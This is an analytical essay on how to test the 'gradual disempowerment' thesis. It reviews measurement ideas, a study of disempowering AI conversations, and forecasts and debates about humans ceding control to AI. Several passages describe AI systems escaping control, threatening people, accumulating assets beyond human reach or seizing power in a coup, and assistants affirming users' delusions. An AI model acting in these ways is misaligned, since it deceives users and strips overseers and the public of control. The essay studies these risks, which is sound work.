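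Proponents could reply that adoption matters even when every user is happy with it, because a programmer who enjoys directing AI may still have become easier to replace, which weakens implicit alignment. I think this reply is right that adoption metrics measure how much institutions still depend on people. But the thesis is that people lose influence *because* institutions stop depending on them. If we treat adoption itself as disempowerment, this claim becomes true by definition and therefore untestable. A fair test needs separate measures of dependence and influence, and has to check whether influence falls after dependence does.

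The post suggests several ways to assess influence more directly. Researchers could interview people who use AI in a given job about how it has affected their control over the work. They could also try formal definitions of power, which roughly measure how well someone in a given position could achieve a wide range of possible goals. The post warns that such definitions can go wrong, because you aren't particularly empowered if an AI hands you a remote control for the universe but doesn't tell you what the buttons do. Suppose the remote has ten buttons and each produces a different outcome. A definition that assumes the best possible choice would rate the holder as fully empowered, even though a holder who has to guess would get the outcome they want only one time in ten.

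#### Predictability

People might be more disempowered when they are less able to predict how a system will behave. In the post's example, a painter who can realise a particular vision is empowered, while someone who prompts a current image generator is closer to a curator, picking from whatever it produces.

Researchers could turn this into a scored test by asking a sample of residents each year to give probabilities for what their council will decide on 20 pending questions, then computing their Brier scores. If the scores got steadily worse after the council handed its analysis to AI, that would be some evidence of lost influence. The test's weakness is that residents may predict decisions accurately without having any influence over them.

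#### Self-report

The simplest method is to ask people whether they feel disempowered. This is cheap and lets people use their own standards, but they may not notice what is happening to them, or may blame AI for something it didn't cause. *I started with a workplace question*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a survey of this kind and asks whether cognitive dependency, or relying on AI for one's thinking, is an early sign of gradual disempowerment. It acknowledges that the answers don't prove that AI causes dependency. It recommends testing next whether people who use AI repeatedly become worse at challenging its output or at doing the task alone.

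#### Rubber-stamping

Many rules for AI require a human to approve its decisions. The LessWrong post suggests testing whether this approval is meaningful by sending overseers examples they should flag and counting how many they miss.

Suppose an office processes 2,000 benefit decisions drafted by AI, and an auditor secretly inserts 100 more that contain serious errors. One official flags 80 of the bad decisions and 40 of the ordinary ones. This official is 40 times as likely to flag a bad decision (80%) as an ordinary one (2%). Another official flags 2 bad decisions and 40 ordinary ones, or 2% of each. This official's flags carry no information, and the office would lose nothing by dropping the review. The auditor must also count flags on ordinary decisions, because an official who flagged everything would catch every error.

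This seems the closest of the post's suggestions to a usable indicator. It has a natural zero, where the overseer does no better than chance, and auditors could repeat it every year. A falsifier might be that officials in some country still catch at least 80% of planted errors ten years after AI began drafting most of its benefit decisions. The 80% threshold is arbitrary, but a proponent who found it too low could name another.

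One reply to the post points out that the test would miss some failures. Planted errors tend to be the kinds auditors already expect. An overseer may also spot a real problem but keep quiet to avoid legal liability, or the institution may respond too slowly for the warning to matter. A complete test would therefore also record what happened after each flag, such as whether the office corrected the decision and how long it took.

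### The Gradual Disempowerment Index

In August 2025 David Duvenaud, another of the paper's authors, talked about a project called the Gradual Disempowerment Index on the 80,000 Hours podcast. He said he wasn't doing much of the work himself, and named "Deger, Jan, some other people". These are Deger Turan, who runs the forecasting platform Metaculus, and presumably Jan Kulveit, both co-authors of the paper.

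The plan was to write concrete questions about whether people will lose control in the way the paper describes, and to have experts and skilled forecasters assign probabilities. Duvenaud said that anyone who disagreed with the thesis at the time had to write their own paper or go on a podcast. He hoped for calibrated markets on all these questions, which would let critics quantify their disagreement more easily.

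No index under that name seems to have come out by late 2026. In July 2026 Metaculus listed three indexes, which covered the spread of AI, readiness for AGI in 2030 and threats to US democracy. A separate website, *Tracking AI Influence*, does refer to gradual disempowerment and collects figures on AI's influence over the economy, culture and other parts of society. It tracks what AI does, so the objection to adoption metrics also applies to it.

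Duvenaud said in the interview that the questions are hard to write because they have to define what it means for a group of people to want something and be unable to get it. Simpler measures are ambiguous. He had suggested watching the rate of sexually transmitted diseases, since a steep fall might mean that people had become too isolated and socially incompetent to meet one another. But it might also mean that public health had improved, or that people had found much better relationships in some new form.

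He also compared humanity to a turkey that a farmer is fattening up to eat. Each daily meal looks to the turkey like evidence that the farmer cares about it. Like the earlier argument about prosperity, this is a good argument against using welfare as an indicator, but it doesn't show that every indicator must fail. A turkey that checked whether it could open the gate would learn something well before the last day. The equivalent for people is to check whether they can still reverse decisions, for example by removing a government or withdrawing an AI system they dislike.

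Duvenaud also worries that people will fight over the definitions. Suppose the indicator is whether more than 10% of GDP goes to humans. He imagines AI-human hybrids demanding that the law count them as human. If they succeeded, the reported share might stay above 10% while nearly all the money went to what he calls machine imposters. Or the hybrids might be successors we would be glad to support.

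A question writer could partly solve this by setting the definition now, for example by counting only people who would have qualified as human under 2025 law. That would stop anyone from changing the result by changing the law. It wouldn't settle whether the result was bad, which Duvenaud admits may be a matter of taste.

He is also working on a method that needs no fixed list of indicators. With Alec Radford, one of the creators of GPT, and a few others, he is trying to train language models only on text from before a certain year, such as 1930. The researchers can then test how well a method for predicting later newspaper headlines would have worked, and apply the same method to a model trained on text up to 2025. This avoids a problem with ordinary forecasting questions, which can give away the answer because people mostly ask about events that became important. But modern text keeps getting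 into the historical data, and a model's score can depend heavily on trivial details of style, such as a president's nickname. Even if the method predicted headlines well, someone would still have to judge which ones meant that people had lost their influence.

### *Who's in Charge?*

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain, Douglas and Duvenaud, January 2026) is the largest attempt so far to measure disempowerment in how people use AI. It analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, held between 12 and 19 December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic.

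The study measures what it calls situational disempowerment, which is narrower than gradual disempowerment. People are situationally disempowered to the extent that they have inaccurate beliefs about reality, make value judgements that aren't truly their own, or act against their values. For example, someone might be deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI assistant might convince them that the forest is worthless scrubland when it is home to endangered species. It might pressure them into putting economic needs first when they care more about the forest. Or they might ask it to draft a public comment and then submit the draft even though it doesn't express their view.

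#### Why the study separates the situational from the structural

The researchers defined disempowerment this way partly because privacy protections limited them to analysing single conversations, and a conversation about a breakup, for example, reveals little about who controls the economy. The definition also deliberately excludes a person's circumstances. A prisoner has far less power than a millionaire, but either can understand their situation and act on their own values within it.

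Sharma and colleagues describe the scenario in *Gradual Disempowerment* as more permanent, structural and pervasive. As people lose their place in the economy and other central systems, they have fewer actions available, however clearly they think. Sharma and colleagues explicitly state that this could happen with or without much situational disempowerment.

People can lose influence over society without being situationally disempowered, and the reverse is also possible. A citizen who correctly understands that voting no longer changes anything, and votes anyway out of conviction, isn't situationally disempowered. Someone in a healthy democracy who is convinced by a chatbot that the neighbours are spies may be. The rate of situational disempowerment is therefore weak evidence for or against the gradual disempowerment thesis.

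Sharma and colleagues suggest that people will probably compete with teams of people and AI assistants before they compete with independent AI agents. If these teams outperformed people working alone, but their work expressed human values less faithfully, an increasing amount of important work would depart from what people want. The study doesn't test this hypothesis.

#### How the researchers measured it

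A transcript rarely reveals a person's true values, so the study mostly measures *potential*, or whether a conversation could lead to distortion. It also looks for signs that distortion happened, such as a user who acts on a false belief or regrets sending a message the AI wrote.

AI models, not the researchers, read the conversations. A small model first removed those with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each kind of distortion in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. It also rated four "amplifying factors" that might make distortion more likely: treating the AI as an authority, emotional attachment to it, dependence on it, and the user's vulnerability.

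| Kind of distortion | Example of severe potential | Rate of severe potential | Rate of signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | The AI confirms a delusion about a government plot | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgement | The user trusts only the AI's ethical guidance | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | None found |
| Action | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | 0.018% |

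The researchers also looked for these signs in conversations with moderate potential, so the last column isn't a subset of the one before it. They think its figures are probably a lower bound, since people who come to regret something may never go back and tell the AI.

About one conversation in 300 showed severe vulnerability. Moderate or severe disempowerment potential was most common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at around 8%. It was below 1% in software development, which made up about 40% of use. If there were 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 would involve severe reality distortion at the same rate.

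In the reality cases, the AI seldom invented things and more often agreed enthusiastically with what the user already believed, such as that relatives and intelligence services were conspiring against them. In the other cases, users typically asked for a moral verdict on a partner, or for the exact words to send, and accepted what the AI gave them. People with marked attachment to the AI most often treated it as a substitute therapist, though treating it as a romantic partner was also common. These are some of the few data on the depth of human-AI relationships, one of the 2025 paper's indicators, but they cover only one company's users in one week.

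The rates are less certain than their precision suggests. Sharma and colleagues report that over 95% of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human's rating. That is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, since a model that rated a moderate case as severe would still meet it. Mistakes also matter more when the thing being counted is rare. A rate of 0.076% corresponds to about 1,140 of the 1.5 million conversations. If the model wrongly rated one conversation in 2,000 as severe, 750 of those cases, about two thirds, would be false. Sharma and colleagues also warn against treating their figures as high-precision estimates.

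#### The trend over time

Anthropic doesn't keep ordinary conversations for long, so the researchers measured the trend using more than 500,000 interactions from the last quarter of 2024 to the last quarter of 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Moderate or severe potential became more common, rising sharply around June 2025, but remained below 10%. Signs of actual distortion rose in the summer and fell towards the end of the period.

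The increase wasn't only due to people talking more about sensitive subjects, because the rate also rose within those subjects. It roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, but it was spread over several months, so the releases alone can't explain it. Users may have become more comfortable revealing their problems.

Different people may also have been leaving ratings. Suppose 40 of every 100 rated conversations are complaints about simple mistakes and 3 have disempowerment potential. If better models eliminate 30 of the complaints, the same 3 conversations are now among 70, and the rate has risen from 3% to 4.3% although nobody has become less empowered. Sharma and colleagues couldn't rule this out, so the trend is little more than a reason to repeat the measurement on a random sample. They have published their prompts and rating scales, so other companies could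 repeat it too.

#### Do users like it?

Conversations with disempowerment potential received a thumbs up more often than average. Users who showed signs of adopting a false belief were also more satisfied than average, while those who showed signs of actual value or action distortion, which often included regret, were much less satisfied. This is a serious problem for self-report as an indicator, because people with distorted beliefs may be the least likely to complain.

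The study also bears on the paper's claim that AI will pursue existing bad incentives more effectively than people did. If companies trained their assistants to maximise thumbs-up ratings, they might be rewarding distortion. To test this, the researchers examined a preference model, a program that developers use in training to predict which replies people will prefer. They wrote 360 prompts designed to tempt an assistant into disempowering replies, generated 32 replies to each, and checked whether the preference model favoured the disempowering ones. Selecting the replies it scored highest did not change the share of disempowering replies much.

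The bad incentive seems to exist in the raw ratings, but this training signal neither amplified nor corrected it, at least on artificial prompts. The claim would look stronger if assistants trained mainly on user ratings became steadily more disempowering over successive versions, and weaker if they didn't.

The hypothesis about human-AI teams could be tested similarly, using the forest example. Researchers could ask people for their views on a local development, then have half of them write a public comment with AI and half without. Judges who don't know which comments were written with AI would then infer each writer's position. If they misread the AI-assisted comments no more often than the others, the proposed path from situational to structural disempowerment would be much less plausible, at least for this kind of work.

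## Dates and probabilities, given and withheld

Even an indicator with a threshold can't be scored without a date and a probability, and *Gradual Disempowerment* contains neither. It describes timing with the words "soon" and "eventually". Its closest phrase to a probability is "substantial risk", which is as vague as the "fair chance" in Good Judgment's poll. Kulveit and colleagues still had the same wording on their website in October 2026, 21 months after publication.

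The paper's first figure, in which wages rise and then collapse, has no dates either. It resembles a simulation in which machines can do everything within 20 years. The authors don't say when the 20 years begin, or that they expect this case rather than a slower one, so the figure doesn't support dating the collapse to the early 2040s.

Writers on gradual disempowerment have a good reason to avoid dates. Their claim is about what happens once AI has replaced people, and a date would tie it to a separate forecast about how quickly AI will do so. Suppose someone gives AI a 50% chance of doing most paid work by 2040, and thinks that if it does, people have a 60% chance of losing their influence within ten years. The chance of both is 30%. If AI progress stalls, neither will happen, and we will have learned nothing about whether the 60% estimate was right.

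This doesn't explain why they left out the 60% or the ten years, since a conditional probability and a time lag can both be stated without predicting a date. Without them, there is no year by which we could say the thesis has failed.

### Critch's forecast

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at UC Berkeley, was much more specific in *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, a 2024 post that the 2025 paper cites. Critch expected AGI before the end of 2029, with 80% confidence, and divided the future into three outcomes:

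- **35%:** people lose control of one of the first AGI systems, and this leads to human extinction. Of this, 28 percentage points fall before 2030, with everyone dead before 2040.
- **50%:** people avoid that, but gradually cede control of the Earth to AGI in a way that also ends in extinction. Of this, 40 points fall between 2030 and 2040, and the last people die between 2040 and 2050.
- **15%:** humanity survives.

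The post calls the 50% "additional" to the 35%. When a reader on LessWrong asked whether the two overlapped, Critch replied that they don't. If an AI system escapes control and then automates industry until nobody can live on Earth, that counts towards the 35%. So among the futures in which nobody loses control of an early AGI, gradual extinction has a probability of 50/65, or about 77%. (The same reply quotes the post as saying 44% where it now says 40%, but 80% of 50% is 40%.)

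In the gradual path, companies automate enough industries to sustain an economy without people, who then die from pollution, resource depletion, war or some mixture of these. Critch expects 1–10% of people to tolerate this willingly, an attitude he calls successionism. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, nobody has to want the outcome. Critch's version therefore includes a claim that we could check now, that more than 1% of AI developers, and perhaps as many as 10%, feel okay with causing human extinction in the service of other goals. He bases this on conversations with hundreds of colleagues. They aren't a random sample, so an anonymous survey could give a better estimate. One commenter objected that people who would strongly oppose extinction hold most of the world's economic and political power. On this view, the difficulty would be convincing them that it was coming.

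The forecast is also narrower than the thesis because it covers only extinction, and people could lose their influence but live on in comfort. Critch thinks people must keep some economic or political power over machines to avoid extinction, "almost by definition". Anyone who finds a comfortable life without power more plausible than he does would put the chance of disempowerment above the chance of extinction.

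### What remains if 2040 passes

Suppose 2040 ends and people haven't ceded control. It is tempting to subtract 40 from 50 and conclude that gradual extinction now has a 10% chance. This is wrong because other outcomes have been ruled out too, and the probabilities of those that remain must add up to 100%. The remaining chance is

*g* / (*g* + *l* + 15)

where *g* is the number of points left for gradual extinction, *l* is the number left for loss of control, and 15 is Critch's figure for survival. The post doesn't say when the last 10 points of gradual extinction or the last 7 of loss of control fall, so the answer depends on what we assume about them.

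| Assumption | *g* | *l* | Remaining chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| We rule out only the 40 points for 2030–2040 | 10 | 35 | 17% |
| We also rule out the 28 points of early loss of control, since people are alive | 10 | 7 | 31% |
| We rule out loss of control entirely | 10 | 0 | 40% |
| The same, but half of the last 10 gradual points fell before 2030 | 5 | 0 | 25% |
| Loss of control is ruled out, but people would notice ceding control only half the time | 30 | 0 | 67% |
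| Loss of control is ruled out, but nobody can tell whether people have ceded control | 50 | 0 | 77% |

The second and third rows seem the fairest readings, which gives a range of 31% to 40%. The uneventful decade reduces the probability a lot. The drop from 50% may look small because surviving the loss-of-control risk had already raised the figure to as much as 77%.

The forecast in the last row is hard to test because Critch expects people to lose control years before they die, so he predicts that people will still be alive in 2040. If their survival were all we could observe, it would raise the probability of gradual extinction, because it would rule out the main rival account of how we die. To learn anything more in 2040, we would need an agreed test of whether people had ceded control, such as whether they could still shut down an automated industry that was poisoning them.

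The test is easier by 2050, because we can see whether people are still alive. If they are, Critch's two statements imply different risks after that. His reply on LessWrong gives an 85% chance that everyone will be dead by 2050. This is his whole extinction forecast, so if people were alive in 2051, no chance of later extinction would remain. The post allows for 10 percentage points of gradual extinction outside the main window. If these fall after 2050, survival to 2051 would leave a 40% chance of later extinction.

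The calculation also assumes that AGI has arrived. If nobody had built it by 2040, Critch could keep all three probabilities and move the dates, though the delay would count against his forecast for AGI itself.

So far we have taken Critch's numbers as given, but if a window passes without the predicted event, we should also trust them less. A sceptic might give gradual extinction a 2% chance by 2040 and a 3% chance after 2040, and otherwise expect survival. A reader who initially trusts Critch and the sceptic equally puts gradual extinction at 27.5%. Critch gave a 25% chance of reaching the situation in the table's third row, and the sceptic gave it 98%, a likelihood ratio of about 4 in the sceptic's favour. In that situation, the reader's trust in Critch should fall from 50% to about 20%, and their probability of gradual extinction should fall from 27.5% to about 11%.

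Critch asks readers to treat the 85% as a forecast they can change, so if people survived, he could say it was because they acted on it. But he also names the action he thinks could prevent gradual extinction, which is worldwide coordination to permanently prioritize industries that serve people, such as healthcare and agriculture. If people survived without any such coordination, he couldn't credit the warning.

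### Duvenaud's 70–80%

Of the paper's six authors, David Duvenaud has publicly estimated the probability of a bad outcome. In the August 2025 interview, Rob Wiblin asked him how he would divide that probability between acute and gradual disempowerment. Duvenaud gave only a total, a 70% to 80% chance of "doom" by 2100.

Duvenaud uses "doom" to mean that he could look at the world in 2100 and see that almost everything he values had been destroyed. People might still exist in some form, for instance as poor digital copies that nobody ever runs. His forecast has a date and a probability, but only he could settle it, because it depends on what he values. When Wiblin asked what the figure would be if he valued a future full of competing intelligent beings that had replaced us, Duvenaud said only 5% or 10%. Two people with different values could therefore agree about every event of the century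 and still disagree by 65 points about the chance of doom. To be scorable, the forecast would have to be about events, such as whether people still own most of the world's wealth.

The missing split may be impossible to supply. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that the most likely course is a period of gradual disempowerment, perhaps until machines do much of the military's work, followed by a coup or some other fast loss of power. Critch's rules would count an AI system's escape from control toward the 35%, however much gradual weakening came before it. Someone else might call the same history gradual disempowerment. Forecasters need to agree on how to classify these mixed cases before they can compare numbers.

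Duvenaud also thinks people might live well for a long time while somewhat disempowered. In his account, the frightening phase comes after the economy has doubled so often that land, power or some other basic resource runs short. He gives no date for this, but he imagines a machine economy hundreds or thousands of times the size of today's. If the shortage began when the economy was 100 to 1,000 times its present size, it would begin in 28 to 42 years at 18% annual growth, the long-run rate in Korinek and Suh's fast scenarios, and in 233 to 349 years at 2%. If people were still living comfortably in 2060, that would be weak evidence against this part of his account at 18% growth and almost no evidence against it at 2%.

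In October 2026, CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* reported researchers' message that the time to prepare is now. People can accept that advice whether they expect disempowerment in 2035 or 2095, so it isn't a forecast.

### How fast is "gradual"?

Commentators have offered dates more readily than probabilities. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* (2025), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees strongly with the paper but warns that "gradual" only means slower than a sudden takeover, and that the process wouldn't take many years. He cites a summary by Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, which suggests 5 to 10 years, a duration that leaves the start date open.

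Mowshowitz also quotes the AI safety researcher David Dalrymple, known as Davidad. Dalrymple said that an irrecoverable loss of control, through economic competition or AI's psychological hold on people, seemed 1 to 5 years away, while extinction was 10 to 20 years away because robotics is hard. If these ranges start in early 2025, the loss of control would come by about 2030 and extinction between 2035 and 2045. Dalrymple gave no probability for either.

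Mowshowitz finds these dates plausible and adds that the point of no return may already have passed. Since anyone can freely download r1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, he thinks humanity may have no way out that it would be willing to take.

Nothing would look different on the day a point of no return passed, so an uneventful 2030 wouldn't refute Dalrymple's claim. But if governments later took one of the drastic steps that Mowshowitz thinks they won't take, such as a worldwide halt to handing economic decisions over to AI, and people kept control as a result, that would show that the point of no return had not passed in 2025. Believers could make the claim testable by listing these steps in advance, which would also show how much they disagree about which steps could still work.

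### "Circa 2049"

The full title of Sahoo's *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (2026) ends with "circa 2049", but Sahoo doesn't argue for that year or mention it again in the paper. He submitted the paper to P-AGI's *Post-AGI Science and Society Workshop*, which asked researchers to take AGI for granted "rather than debate timelines". So 2049 is a setting for the scenario, and it would be unfair to score it as a forecast.

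The paper does contain a model with a clock. Sahoo argues that AI systems will direct governments' attention to whatever causes most outrage, so that officials keep reacting to crises, hand more decisions to AI and lose the ability to challenge it. In the model, this ability, *C*, changes each year as follows:

*C* next year = *C* × (1 − 0.08*D* − 0.09*U*)

*D* is the share of decisions that AI makes without human deliberation, and *U* is 1 if people's ability goes unused that year and 0 otherwise. When *C* falls below a threshold, rebuilding it costs more than institutions will pay. Sahoo finds that *C* falls below the threshold in 15 to 20 years with the values shown, 8 to 12 if ability erodes faster, and 40 to 50 if it erodes slowly. With ordinary safeguards, such as formal channels for contesting AI decisions, it takes 25 to 35 years.

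If the years are counted from 2026, when Sahoo's example fixes society's values, the central estimate is 2041 to 2046 and the full range is 2034 to 2076. If they are counted from the arrival of AGI, every date depends on when AGI arrives, and neither starting point gives 2049 specifically.

The date depends heavily on the threshold, but the text gives no number for it. If AI makes every decision and people's ability goes unused, *C* shrinks by 17% a year, falling below half its original level in 4 years, a tenth in 13 and a twentieth in 17.

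Sahoo tests the model on the US federal budget and finds that spending on prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024. He also puts prevention at about 52% of all federal spending in 2024, which would make the whole budget about $177 billion. The real budget is trillions of dollars, so at least one of these figures must be wrong or mislabelled. Even with correct figures, the test would cover years in which AI made few of the decisions.

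Sahoo stresses that the timing varies but the endpoint doesn't, and treats this as a sign that the result is robust. But the equation has no term for rebuilding ability, so *C* falls in every year in which AI makes any decisions alone. If AI keeps making them at a steady rate, *C* must eventually cross any threshold above zero. To find out whether real institutions behave this way, we would have to compare how quickly officials lose a skill with how quickly they regain it when they start practising again.

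## The main crux: whether aligned AI systems would be enough

Gradual disempowerment can happen only if people fail to stop it, even with very capable AI to help them. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, doubted that they would fail. In January and February 2025, he debated this with Duvenaud, Kulveit and Krueger, three of the paper's authors, in the comments on the LessWrong post presenting it. Both sides made predictions about the same situation and named some of their cruxes, so the exchange is unusually useful for testing the thesis.

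### Greenblatt's prediction

Greenblatt doubts that humanity would lose its influence in the way the paper describes if developers achieved single-single alignment with a low alignment tax. Single-single alignment means that one AI system reliably does what one person or principal intends. The alignment tax is the extra time and money needed to align a system, plus any performance lost by doing so.

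Greenblatt expects people to ask AI for advice. Before changing how they run a company or a ministry, they would ask where the change would lead, and if the answer was that every human would lose power, they would do something else. He also expects people to have AI representatives, systems that each look after one person's interests. A company's shareholders could then let AI make all its decisions, because their representatives would warn them if the company stopped serving them and they could vote to change it. He thinks what matters is who ultimately gets to spend the profits. If a few organisations escaped human control anyway, he thinks the rest of the world could take them to court and would at worst lose a fraction of its resources.

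Kulveit replied that even the most powerful people have less freedom than this assumes, because chief executives and prime ministers often end up serving the institutions they lead. Companies and states develop and deploy most AI, and he thinks these institutions are much less aligned with people than they seem. He imagined an AI adviser telling its user that avoiding disempowerment would take a massive reform of the government. The adviser then declines to help, because destabilising the government is illegal, and offers mental health advice instead.

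The two sides are closer than they sound. Greenblatt agreed that people would be in trouble if they aligned every AI system to the mission of some institution, but he thinks the people in charge are too savvy to give away their power like that. Duvenaud described a government whose factions fight over the instructions of its AI until the system serves the growth of one power structure. Greenblatt accepted that such infighting could cause an existential problem if it left the AI with goals seriously at odds with humanity's. They disagree about how likely people are to let this happen.

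Greenblatt predicts that *some* humans will keep most of the power, which could hold even if nearly everyone lost their influence. He worries about power grabs and allows for extreme inequality. If a thousand shareholders controlled the whole economy through obedient AI in 2060, and everyone else lived on what they handed out, he would have been right. A fair test therefore needs one indicator for the share of resources that humans control in total and another for the share that the bottom 99% control. A collapse in the first would refute him, but a collapse in the second alone would do little to separate the two views, since both allow for it.

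### Can people copy what a rival does?

Greenblatt's view relies on the strategy-stealing assumption, which the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano set out in 2019. Under this assumption, people with aligned AI can copy any strategy a rival uses and so keep their share of influence. Suppose an unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and people control 99%. If the AI finds a good way to turn its 1% into more influence, such as building chip factories, people can tell their own AI to do the same with each 1% they control. If every 1% does equally well on average, people still have 99%.

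Christiano listed many ways this could fail. Some strategies are hard to copy. For instance, an AI system could threaten to kill people, and they might have no matching threat because the system is less fragile than they are.

People also want things other than influence. If the AI spends everything on shaping the future and people spend only a tenth, Christiano suggests the AI might end up with about 10% of the influence instead of 1%. He regards this as a one-time disadvantage for people. That seems right if they set aside a tenth of their wealth and let it grow untouched. But if they consume nine tenths of their income every year while the AI reinvests all of its income, they will fall further behind each year.

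#### People who do not want wise advice

Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, raised a different problem in the thread, which he half-jokingly called the "Law of Conservation of Wisdom". An AI that satisfies people's preferences won't make them any wiser. If someone prefers not to cause trouble or question a cherished belief, an obedient assistant will respect that preference even if it ends in ruin. An assistant that steered its user towards wiser preferences might produce better results, but it would be manipulating the user by design, so it is unclear who would be in control.

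One commenter replied that the people who listen to good advice would keep their influence, so if only 1% of people listened, human control over the future would shrink a hundredfold but wouldn't vanish. Byrnes answered that some problems can't be solved unless nearly everyone listens. For example, a dangerous race would continue if half the relevant decision-makers let their AI negotiate a treaty to end it and the other half thought the idea was stupid.

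Byrnes also noticed that Christiano seems to treat a bad outcome for the user as proof that the AI was misaligned. Under that rule, nothing could refute the claim that aligned AI is enough, because every failure would count as misalignment. To avoid this, auditors would have to establish whether people's AI assistants follow instructions and give honest forecasts before checking whether those people kept their influence.

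#### Owners who lose ground

In Greenblatt's account, shareholders keep their power through ownership. In *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*, the AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that ownership protects people poorly when the economy changes fast. Europe's landed aristocrats entered the Industrial Revolution with most of the capital and control of the political system, but within 100 to 200 years they were at best minor players. Growth came from new kinds of capital, such as factories and railways, and mostly from new firms. Investors today face a similar difficulty, because no fund lets them buy a stake in every start-up. Managers also know far more about a business than its owners do, and Millidge expects this gap to widen when the managers are AI systems.

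Small losses would add up. If 1% of the value goes to newcomers in each "economic generation", the original owners' share halves after 69 generations. Millidge thinks that incumbents today probably keep less than half of the value in each generation. If they kept exactly half, the original owners' share would fall below 1% after seven generations.

Millidge is predicting relative disempowerment, expects it to take many decades or even centuries, and thinks people will probably live much better than now in the meantime. The prediction depends on AI systems accumulating wealth for themselves. A commenter objected that if alignment worked and didn't make AI systems less competitive, they would all be working to enrich their human owners. It would be as if aristocrats with half the capital had also had half the industrialists and workers devoted to making them richer.

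The objection seems sound, and Millidge himself proposes preventing the emergence of AI populations that can replicate, trade and support themselves. The sign to watch for is therefore AI systems holding assets that no person or human-run organisation can take back. Without such assets, wealth could still pass from old owners to new ones, but the new owners would be human.

### Krueger's two teams

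David Krueger considers today's institutions highly dysfunctional and expects competition to decide what happens. Once AI can simulate a meeting in seconds, he argues, it will be "organizational suicide" to wait hours or weeks for humans to reach an informed decision. He offered a simple model with two competing teams, A and B, each made up of humans and AI:

1. Both teams start with their humans in charge.
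2. The humans in A ask their AI to make A as powerful as possible by the end of the week.
3. The humans in B ask for the same, on the condition that they are sure to stay in charge.
4. The team with more power at the end of the week survives.

Krueger predicts that A will survive and that its humans will no longer be in power.

The outcome depends mostly on the last rule. If the teams start level and B's condition puts it at any disadvantage, B is behind at the end of the week and disappears, whether the disadvantage is 20% or 0.01%. If there is no disadvantage, the teams tie. The model also assumes that A's AI gains something by pushing its humans aside. A's humans never told it not to, but if an AI that obeys them is just as competitive as one that doesn't, they would have lost nothing by telling it.

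### Greenblatt's revision

Greenblatt accepted the general form of the model but asked why both teams couldn't survive, how much power B would lose relative to A, and whether that loss would be one-time or ongoing. In his version, A and B are AI companies, and governments and everyone else do nothing. A wants power for the AI systems descended from its own, while B wants its humans to control as many resources as possible. B is equally likely to be anywhere from three months behind A to three months ahead.

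If developers have solved alignment, B's AI can pursue power exactly as A's does. It only has to defer to its humans about how to use the resources in the long run and spend a tiny fraction of them on keeping those humans alive. Greenblatt estimates that feeding humanity costs about 1% of GDP today, and the fraction would fall as the economy grew. So even if the winner takes everything, B wins almost half the time.

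If alignment is still unsolved, B pauses for a month to work on safety, and Greenblatt supposes that this gives it a 50% chance of success. B now wins the race only if it was more than one month ahead. That covers two of the six months in the range, so the chance that B wins with an AI its humans control is

(2/6) × (1/2) = 1/6

This is 1/6, a third of the original 1/2. Otherwise, A wins (4/6) or B wins with an AI it failed to align (1/6).

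The comparison with 1/2 makes the pause look worse than it is, because B would have a 1/2 chance only if its AI were aligned without extra work. If B skips the pause and its AI is aligned with probability *q*, B's humans keep control with probability *q*/2, so the pause is worthwhile for them whenever *q* is below 1/3.

The random lead also matters. In Krueger's model, a one-day delay makes B lose the race. In Greenblatt's, it lowers B's chance of winning from 50% to about 49.4%, so a small alignment tax reduces that chance only slightly, provided that the tax delays B only once.

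Greenblatt identified this as a crux. He thought Krueger expected a perpetual alignment tax, whereas he himself expected a one-time tax to be enough. The difference matters a lot in his own model. If B needed a second month of safety work that A skipped, its chance of winning the race would fall from 1/3 to 1/6, and a third month would leave it with no chance. Without the winner-takes-all rule, B would decline more slowly. If it lost 1% of its power relative to A every week, its share of their combined power would still fall from 50% to 37% in one year and 7% in five. A single loss of 10% would leave its share at 47% permanently.

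Krueger had already given reasons to expect that insisting on aligned AI would repeatedly put people at a competitive disadvantage. An obedient AI might offer to build a successor that will make its user win but has only a 90% chance of being aligned, and the user might say yes. After five such offers, the chance that the user's AI is still aligned would be 59%. He added that even if a system is aligned, trusting it without strong evidence is irresponsible, and gathering that evidence is expensive, so competitors who skip this step will get ahead.

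Greenblatt didn't think any of this amounted to gradual disempowerment. In his unsolved case, people lose power because B failed to align its AI and A never cared about human control. The disagreement is partly about labels, like the one over a gradual weakening that ends in a coup. Forecasters could avoid it by asking whether the winning company had the means to align its AI and chose not to use them.

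### How the argument moved after February 2025

Each side has since moved a little towards the other. By April, Duvenaud had conceded that AI agents aligned to a person or organisation would at some point start working on the problem for them.

On 31 May, Greenblatt published *The best approaches for mitigating “the intelligence curse” (or gradual disempowerment)*. The "intelligence curse" is a related worry that people will lose power because their labour is no longer valuable. He argued that giving everyone a competitive, aligned AI representative before they lost their power would mostly resolve the problem, but he found it somewhat unclear whether good representatives would arrive before much of the disempowerment had happened. To get them sooner, he proposed requiring AI companies to let outsiders customise their models, so that many firms could compete to offer the version most loyal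 to its user. He still doubted that all humans would lose power, though he thought a smaller group might well end up with much more of it.

One commenter argued that the timing can't work. As long as a user's skill makes a difference, corporations and governments will get more out of AI than ordinary people do. By the time skill stops mattering, ordinary people's labour will already be worthless and they will have nothing to bargain with. That conclusion is too strong, because people could still have votes and savings, but the argument shows that when representatives arrive matters as much as how good they are.

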